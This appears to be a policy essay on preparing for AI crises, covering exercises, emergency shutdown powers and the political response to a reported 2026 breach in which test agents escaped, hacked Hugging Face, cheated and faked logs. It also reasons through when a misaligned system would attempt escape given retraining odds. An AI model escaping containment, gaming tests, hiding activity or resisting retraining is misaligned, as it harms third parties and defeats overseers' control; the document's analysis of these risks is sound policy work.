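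*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions RAND ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, to launch cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed triggers for action, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk, and acting against a company that the state had funded meant admitting a failure. Then a rival published the weights of an equally capable model, and the officials lost most of their leverage over the first developer.

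Chatham House would give this work to the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up. Teams from allied institutes would diagnose a threat together and advise governments, as the World Health Organization's teams do in an epidemic. The institutes already test models together and have agreements with the main developers, so they would have a head start over a new body.

Organisations outside government can also prepare. Some people in AI policy want each group in the field to be ready for a "February 2020" moment, when AI suddenly becomes the most important issue in the world, as COVID-19 was about to be then. Each group would pick the one to three crises it thinks most likely to cause this, write a detailed runbook for them and update it twice a year. The runbook would list specific tasks, such as who calls which official on the first day and which proposal they send. The group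 would then work out what it should do before the crisis, which is often to get to know the staff who brief the decision-makers.

The case for a runbook is that officials in a crisis have no time to think and fall back on what they already know. In 2008 Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank, drew on his years of academic work on the Great Depression. Some groups say this kind of planning helped them respond to the July 2026 breach, although they are judging their own work. Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* describes a much larger effort in Britain before the Second World War, a "War Book" with checklists and staffing rosters for every department.

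### Planning for capabilities

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) starts from what a government would have to be able to do, because experts disagree so widely about which AI crises are likely. Most crisis plans start from a few likely events instead.

They first collected just under 30 scenarios of four kinds: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to fit each combination, giving up to eight scenarios per kind. For cyberattacks, the features are whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many actors have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. They aimed for variety and ignored likelihood.

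They then listed 65 capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing a model or cutting off computing power. They rated a capability against each scenario by asking:

1. Does the scenario call for it?
2. Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
3. Would the response fail without it?
4. How much would it help?
5. How much harm would it do?

Finally, a government chooses a rule for setting priorities. A cautious government might consider only measures that do little harm, while another might prepare only for the worst scenarios.

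The pilot covered 13 of the 65 capabilities. The research team rated the capabilities itself, each at most twice, so the results are more illustrations than findings. Twelve of the 13 generally needed preparation. Loss-of-control scenarios called for a capability that a government could not improvise in 62% of cases and concentration-of-power scenarios in 57%, compared with 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. This difference is plausible, since governments already have health agencies and cyber defence centres.

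Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. Such coordination nearly always helps, but it is rarely enough to stop a crisis outright. When the team counted only measures that would do so, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios. Containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%, the highest share.

A small team judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios. If a government had a 90% chance of having each one ready, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 28% chance of having all 12. The team may have been too quick to call capabilities indispensable, because people often find substitutes in an emergency. Even so, the result is a reason to distrust any plan that depends on a long series of steps.

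Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments take two cheap measures for now: name a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and check which contacts they already have with developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. The method shows what a government should have, but not when to build the expensive parts.

### Stopping a system that is already loose

Chatham House asks developers to build two kinds of safety device into their systems. A circuit breaker interrupts a model when it starts to produce something dangerous, such as a way to overcome the main obstacle to making a weapon. A kill switch shuts down or pauses the system. Both work well only while the operator controls the computers involved.

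Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". In the impossible cases, an emergency response comes too late, and only earlier measures to limit what an AI system could attack would help. For these cases, money spent on backup controls for water and electricity would do more good than new government emergency powers.

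Officials have found few good options in simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which 50 people, including current and former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world. The players doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines, and did not know which infrastructure to unplug first. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

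*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools that would counter the rogue system. A pulse or a shutdown would also disable hospitals, payments and the communications that responders need. A government that has prepared no less drastic response may have to choose between measures like these and doing nothing.

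### One plan, hour by hour

Suppose Parliament has passed Sobel's amendment as drafted, and British data centres have installed the equipment and held their drills. On a Friday evening, while a US developer is testing an unreleased model, the model copies itself to rented servers in Britain and three other countries.

At hour 0, the developer's monitors raise an alert, and staff have to decide whether it is real. Before the July breach, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a similar alert. The British plan does not require a US company to notify the British government.

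**Hour 6.** Pumps fail at three English water companies, which report a cyberattack. Officials suspect a hostile state.

At hour 12, ministers meet and the plan stalls for the first time, because the minister needs reasonable grounds to believe that AI contributed to the attack and nobody has any. Players in the RAND exercises had the same difficulty. It mattered because they would have mobilised against China if China was to blame, but sought its help against a rogue AI. Ministers can still take steps that make sense whoever is responsible, such as strengthening the defences of other utilities.

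**At hour 20**, the developer tells the US government what has happened, which passes the news on. Ministers now know that AI is involved, but their lawyers point out that the model was never available to the public, so the power may not apply. They argue about this for several hours.

At hour 26, the minister decides to act and risk a challenge in court, and must now work out which data centres to close. The model rented its servers under false names, and the cloud companies are still searching their records. One of the likely sites also hosts hospital records.

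At hour 30, the cloud companies identify two sites. The order goes out over the secure line, and both data centres shut down within the hour because their staff have practised. The copies in the other three countries keep running, and British officials start looking for the right people to call.

**Day 7.** The minister reports to Parliament. Only now does a draft treaty become useful.

If the number of copies doubled every three hours, there would be 16 by hour 12 and about 1,000 by hour 30. The switch and the drills worked, but earlier delays used up most of the time they could have saved. The cheapest improvements would be a definition that covers unreleased models, a duty to notify foreign governments, and a list of contacts abroad. A trained team and better records from cloud companies would be needed to trace the attack faster, but they would cost more and take longer to put in place.

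### Plans for the wrong crisis

Planners often prepare for the wrong event. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the plans for it did not anticipate how easily people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that US officials once used for national planning involved terrorism. Peter Huang, who took part in a simulation described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such crises, and that writing one to cover them all seemed impossible.

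Treaty modules and capability-based planning are both attempts to answer this objection, but neither removes it, since somebody still has to choose the modules and the scenarios. However, a secure phone line or a backup for the water supply is useful in many crises, including ones unrelated to AI. The objection is much stronger against detailed texts. A treaty on AI-designed pathogens would help little after a banking collapse, and politicians might pass it anyway because it was ready.

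### Abuse of emergency powers

A minister with the power to close a data centre could use it to take a news site offline or ruin a company. Sobel's amendment has safeguards, but most apply after the shutdown. It does not limit how long an order can last, and Parliament would get a debate but no guaranteed vote. Operators could ask the High Court for relief, including compensation, when ministers enforce the rules against them. That right does not clearly cover the original shutdown order, although an operator could probably challenge the order through ordinary judicial review.

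Governments may also reuse a power with fewer checks. In August 2026, British ministers sought authority to ban risky technology suppliers from critical sectors, adapting the powers they had used against the Chinese company Huawei. Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order. Elle Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a clause proposed in October would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

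The best reply is that a frightened legislature would probably grant wider powers with less debate, as Congress did in the PATRIOT Act. Legislators who draft a power in calm times can define its trigger and have it expire unless they renew it. This reply is persuasive only if they include such limits. A shutdown order that lapsed after, say, seven days without a parliamentary vote would be safer than the present draft and would hardly slow an emergency response.

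### Hoping for a crisis

People whose policies can pass only after a disaster may start to want one, or to treat weak evidence as a sign of one. Chatham House states that crises are not desirable and calls its approach "second-best", but it advises governments to present an AI crisis as a shared international threat. Officials who chose that message in advance could stick to it even if the cause turned out to be one company's carelessness.

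Runbooks carry a similar risk, because a group that declares an emergency too early will make officials less willing to listen next time, including to other groups. Supporters of the February 2020 idea acknowledge this, but expect people to open their runbooks too late more often than too early because they fear embarrassment. That may be true of cautious organisations, but it is less likely to be true of campaigners, who gain attention by raising the alarm.

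Groups can reduce the temptation by writing down which events would justify using the runbook, and by asking someone outside the organisation to judge whether one has occurred. Governments could similarly have a joint technical team establish the cause before ministers settle on a message.

Critics also ask why anyone should prepare policies for a crisis instead of campaigning for them now. Supporters reply that people can do both. Preparing and campaigning compete for staff and money, but much of the work serves both, since a well-drafted bill and a good relationship with a legislator's staff are useful with or without a crisis.

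## The Hugging Face breach and the political response in 2026

Supporters of pre-drafted policy usually have to argue from old disasters such as Chernobyl. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 gave them an example from AI. Many people called it a warning shot, and legislators already had some relevant drafts. The useful questions about each government response are whether a draft existed before July, whether anyone used it, and whether the result is binding.

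### The breach and the first reports of it

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get information that would raise their scores. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm. Several experts said they could not judge how serious the breach was because OpenAI had released so few details.

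Some of those details reached Congress only in September. Chris Painter, president of METR, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The members of Congress who reacted in July knew almost none of this.

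### Drafts and powers from June

The US government had begun to tighten its oversight of AI before the breach. At the start of June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary pre-release reviews of the most advanced models, lasting up to a month.

Later that month the Commerce Department went further and placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls.

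In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and explain how they managed catastrophic risks, including risks from models they used only internally. Violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called that part a "generational mistake".

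### Two bills in two days

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills on advanced AI.

One was the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four others had taken from their June draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that officials could adjust. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) adds that the largest developers would have to hire licensed outside auditors, and that an under secretary at the Commerce Department would oversee them. The breach made the bill's introduction timely but had little to do with its contents. The sponsors had said in June that they would take comments and then introduce a bill, so they would probably have done so without the breach.

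The other was the AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $2 million a day for having no switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. A federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. Lieu and Moran had probably started writing the bill before OpenAI's disclosure, since two days is very little time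 to write one.

The switch would probably not have prevented the July breach. OpenAI was able to stop its models once it understood what they were doing, but they had been active over a weekend on a testing system that an OpenAI employee said the company did not monitor by default. A government department can only shut down a system that it knows is out of control, so monitoring and prompt reporting would have done more in July. The bill would be more useful if a developer refused to stop a dangerous model or had lost the means to do so.

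### The Senate in September

The Senate's first inquiries came seven weeks after the disclosure. On 10 September, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into the breach. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies what they needed to assess its models.

Congress is usually in recess in August, which explains part of the delay. But the inquiries also followed two other events that week. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, a former employer, was acting responsibly. The next day Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a Claude model reaching outside systems during a test. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) says that lawmakers appeared to be responding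 to Coxon as well as to the breach. That same week Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator set safety rules.

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems caused. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained that criminal statutes usually require proof of what a person intended, which is difficult when an AI agent has acted by itself. He suggested strict liability for physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, so that nobody would have to prove intent or carelessness.

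The senators disagreed about China more than about the breach. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, doubted that China would pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also worried about falling behind. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, replied that a government that tightly restricts the internet was unlikely to let rogue AI agents operate freely in its economy. Gallego's point is good when applied to escaped agents, but China could restrict those and still race to build more capable models.

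A hearing cannot impose legal requirements, and the Senate made no progress on a bill to do so. The negotiators were John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms that aides had described to Reuters. Developers would have a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. The bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and they had not published any text.

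In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) judged the window for acting before the November elections "essentially shut". Two weeks later, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz had already cancelled a committee session on the bill, planned for before the August recess, to focus on child safety. He said any session would now have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

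Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senators usually fast-track a bill by asking for unanimous consent, and a single objection defeats the request. If they did so here, the failures are weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bills.

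### The White House accord

Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in early September. On 19 September he announced an "AI Force" to guide AI development and promised not to hinder the industry. About a week later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into or probed US government websites. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

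The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
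4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The wording about hacking follows disclosures by three of the signatories, so the breach and the later incidents clearly influenced the text. FRONTIER had already proposed the outside auditors in July and would have made them a legal duty for the largest developers, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

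A voluntary accord took far less time than a law, and six major companies signed it at once. It has also led the administration's task force, since renamed the SI Force, to tell frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Compliance will be easy to check, but the quality of the auditors will be harder to judge because the companies choose them.

### The elections and three stronger bills

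Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. The question combined two issues, and people who object to data centres may be worried about their electricity bills, so the poll is weak evidence that voters were reacting to escaped AI agents.

Stronger bills followed within a month. Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, then published a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan revised FRONTIER. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

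| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican, House | A Democrat, Senate | A Democrat, House |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| What a model needs before release | To meet government safety standards | Government approval | No binding federal standard |
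| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The bottom row shows how far the politics had moved since June, when Trahan's own draft would have overridden state laws. The change has left the revised bill without Obernolte's formal support, although Trahan says they are still talking.

SAFE deals most directly with the July breach. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, which would cover unreleased models like the one that broke into Hugging Face. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The regulator could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Slower growth would also leave more time to act after any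 future warning.

But most of SAFE would not apply until 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, its main duties would begin in July 2028, two years after the breach. Hobbhahn told the Senate hearing that leading developers might build fully automated AI researchers within two years, so the rules could take effect around the time the danger they are meant to control appears. The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. This order makes sense if the regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but for more than a year officials would have to decide whether to halt a model without the tests that are supposed to inform that decision.

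None of the three bills has passed. Bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Even if they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. A veto is not certain, as Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's approval scheme as formalising what the administration already does.

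The new majority also has to decide who will write the law. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI committee because it would take work from their own committees. Much of Congress's attention to AI in late November and early December went to a scandal about Nvidia and chip sales to China, which has little to do with escaped agents.

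### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union already had a binding law, the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the act exempts research, so it might not cover tests like OpenAI's.

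Britain also had a proposed amendment before the breach, Alex Sobel's on last-resort powers, but ministers chose to write their own proposals. Neither the amendment nor the ministers' proposals are binding until Parliament passes them.

Axios reported that after a US-China summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The channel is the more useful result for now, because it would give officials someone to call when an AI system crosses a border.

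| Response | Did a text exist before the breach? | Position in early December 2026 | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably, at least in part | Introduced in July | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, the June draft | Revised version published | No |
| Senate negotiators' bill | None published | Talks stalled in September | No |
| White House accord | None published | Signed, with an auditor deadline of 31 December | Only "morally", in Trump's words |
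| SAFE AI Act | None published | Discussion draft | No |
| MONITOR Act | None published | Introduced in the Senate | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, a law since 2024 | Investigations reportedly planned | Yes, though lawyers dispute whether it covers tests |
| British cyber bill | Yes, though ministers wrote new amendments | Amended proposals before Parliament | Not until it passes |
| US–China incident channel | None published | Announced in September | No |

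California did pass new laws in early September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill that sets up a system for certifying independent AI evaluators and another that sets up a system for registering AI auditors. Both had been before the legislature since early 2025. Like the EU's act, they fit the pattern of earlier crises, in which the texts governments could use quickly were the ones people had already debated.

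### Separating the breach from later events

Judging roughly by the order of events, the breach alone led to one new bill in Congress and no law. Between 21 July and 8 September, before Coxon resigned, Congress produced two bills, one of which was mostly a June draft. The Senate inquiries, the accord and the hearing came after Coxon's resignation and several more disclosures, and the three stronger bills appeared after the elections.

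That probably understates the breach's effect. The breach gave other developers a reason to search their own records and made reporters more interested in what those developers found, so the later incidents were not entirely separate. Coxon's warning might have received less attention in a quieter year. The elections may get too much credit. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published their outline only 16 days after the vote, so they had almost certainly been working on it for some time. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, Jacobs cited models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies, and Beyer mentioned recent incidents and experts' warnings.

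The incidents most plausibly had a cumulative effect. The breach introduced the idea that a leading company could lose control of its models, and each later disclosure made it harder to treat the breach as a freak event. If so, anyone planning for a policy window should expect a series of events over several months and be ready to revise a draft as they happen, as Trahan did with FRONTIER.

Semafor's reporters had described the window as nearly shut, but a month later Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that it felt "wide open". Both could be right, because the reporters were judging the Senate's calendar before the elections and Hashim was judging the public mood. Hashim's concern was that a weak bill could use up the opportunity. Anthropic had been circulating a draft to lawmakers that Hashim considered much weaker than FRONTIER, and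 that arguably made it even harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Companies, like campaign groups, can prepare bills for a crisis, and they have more lawyers to draft them than most of those groups do.

### Overreaction, or too little

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made the sceptics' case in the first week, saying that the abilities that let a model attack a network also help people analyse threats and build defences. He added that OpenAI needed to raise money and had long described its models as dangerous, which investors took to mean that they were powerful. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports a related argument that the result should have surprised no one, because OpenAI's staff had turned off some safeguards for the test.

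The suspicion about motives explains little here, though it is reasonable. Hugging Face reported the attack before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved, and OpenAI's disclosure led to a Senate investigation of the company and a lawsuit against it. The point about safeguards explains why the models would hack, but not why a test environment that OpenAI had called "highly isolated" failed to contain them.

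A better argument for light regulation is that existing law may be enough. This fits the earlier warnings from the Cato Institute and Lawfare about costly or premature rules. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the case has no merit. Florida is separately trying to stop the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. A court could therefore bind OpenAI before Congress does. Ohm agreed that existing laws might apply, but expected a lot of confusing case law and preferred a clear statute.

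Delay also had one benefit. If Congress had rushed the June draft into law after the breach, a federal version would have replaced the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and states could not have passed stronger ones for three years. By December, all three leading bills left stronger state laws in place, as most safety groups had wanted.

Those groups still think the response was too weak. On 16 September ARI (2026), the group Carson leads, joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and others in a letter to the Senate. They wrote that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, and they asked for mandatory independent audits and for the government, not the companies, to set the standards. Two weeks later the White House accord provided for only voluntary audits.

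The critics are right about the result so far. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress has passed none of the bills described here. Other developers have publicly promised to prevent their models from breaking into companies, but no new federal law would require them to tell anyone if it happened.

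## What happens if no warning comes or it comes too late

Congress may still pass a law before something worse than the July breach happens, but nothing guarantees it. Waiting for a warning is safe only if the lead time is longer than the whole response:

lead time > time to notice + time to explain + time to decide + time to put measures in place.

All three strategies need the warning to come early enough to leave time to respond. If-then commitments and pre-drafted policies mostly shorten the time to decide, but for a new law, putting the decision into effect often takes the longest.

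### An 18-month delay

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, its law on advanced AI, in June 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 18 months after the legislature passed it.

Suppose a new warning appears on the day that law takes effect. People need two months to notice and explain it, about as long as OpenAI took to disclose the breach in July 2026 after first detecting irregular activity in May. Congress then takes six months to pass another law, which would be quick, and it takes effect 18 months later. The table compares this with faster responses, using invented but plausible delays.

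| Response | Notice and explain | Decide | Put in place | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law written after the warning | 2 months | 6 months | 18 months | March 2029 |
| Law drafted beforehand | 2 months | 1 month | 18 months | October 2028 |
| Law drafted beforehand, with a regulator already staffed | 2 months | 1 month | 3 months | July 2027 |
| Emergency power already in force | 2 months | Days | Days | March 2027 |

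On some tentative extrapolations, AI will be able by the middle of 2028 to carry out AI research projects that take people months. This forecast comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only the last two responses come before mid-2028. Having a draft ready saves five months, and having a regulator ready saves another fifteen.

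The warning would have had to come in about May 2026 for the slowest response to be in force by mid-2028. OpenAI first noticed something odd that month, so a law prompted by the breach could take effect just in time if Congress passed it in January 2027. Mid-2028 is only a reference date, and the danger could come later or from a less capable system.

The lead time needed also depends on the danger. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) note in *The Next Mythos Moments* that software companies may have needed only a few weeks to fix the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model could find. Vaccines, protective equipment and disease surveillance take far longer to prepare.

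### When AI does the research

The lead time could shrink sharply if AI systems take over AI research. Better systems would do more research, which would produce still better systems. But each advance may also make the next one harder to find. Chan and colleagues compare the two effects with a number, r. After full automation, progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same pace if r is 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Estimates of r from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9.

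If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would be ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. A law passed on the day of full automation, with an 18-month delay, would take effect around the time progress became that fast. By then, AI would have made roughly four to six years of progress at today's pace, depending on how the acceleration was spread over the period. A safety margin that lasts nine months today would then last about four weeks.

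This acceleration may not happen. Experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues found mixed evidence on computing power and no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would limit progress. The estimates of r also rest on limited data. The tenfold figure is a good reason to prepare, but it is too uncertain to use for choosing a date.

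Automation can also remove the people who would notice a warning. By Anthropic's count, the share of its research and development work done by AI with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

### Dangers without a usable warning

A capable system might hide its aims until it could achieve them. Suppose a system with aims its developer would reject has a 10% chance of escaping now and would have a 60% chance in a year if it isn't retrained. If it expects a 50% chance of being retrained before then, waiting gives it a 30% chance of success, so it waits. If it expects a 90% chance of being retrained, waiting gives it only a 6% chance, so it tries now and probably fails in public. Developers who often retrain or replace their models may therefore see more warnings than those who rarely do.

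Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots" in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Any usable warning would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. After an AI-assisted pandemic, for example, developers might ask for permission to hurry to build AI that could defend against the next one.

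This argument is strongest if developers pass quickly from systems they can control to systems they cannot, which automated research would make more likely.

Harm can also build up without any event for people to respond to. Chan and colleagues worry that automating important government work would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs to seize power. No single contract to automate an office would look like a crisis. A commitment to act at a numerical threshold could catch a gradual change like this, if someone were measuring it.

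The first serious failure might itself be the catastrophe. Even a smaller disaster is useful only if engineers can learn from it. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause of the 1967 Apollo 1 fire to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI developers could diagnose a model this way. They say developers instead retrain a misbehaving model until the misbehaviour becomes rare.

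### Evidence that stays inside the company

Sometimes there is a warning, but outsiders never hear of it. Booth describes the laws in California and New York as requiring reports only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The rules are somewhat broader than that. California's law, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

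- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines using those figures
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

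Laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition. A developer that loses control of a model for a week may therefore have nothing to report if nobody is hurt and the deception clause does not apply.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied this definition to the July breach. Nobody had been injured, so only the deception clause could apply. They thought the clause's hardest requirement to meet was an increase in catastrophic risk. In August a California official told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Outside investigators later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception but doesn't settle whether catastrophic risk increased.

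Arnold and Llerena object that the clause is circular. A developer often cannot tell whether an incident shows a greater risk until someone investigates it, and the report is supposed to provide the information for that investigation.

An earlier version of New York's law had a lower threshold, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. A reportable incident could include a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this suggested that it could cause critical harm. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, says that version would have covered the breach and that OpenAI and others lobbied to weaken it. By August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

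A report might not reach the public either. California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Those summaries could reveal a gradual danger, but how much they reveal depends on how thoroughly the company looks for one.

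OpenAI let researchers from two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the breach. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had worked.

### Yudkowsky's argument that there is no fire alarm

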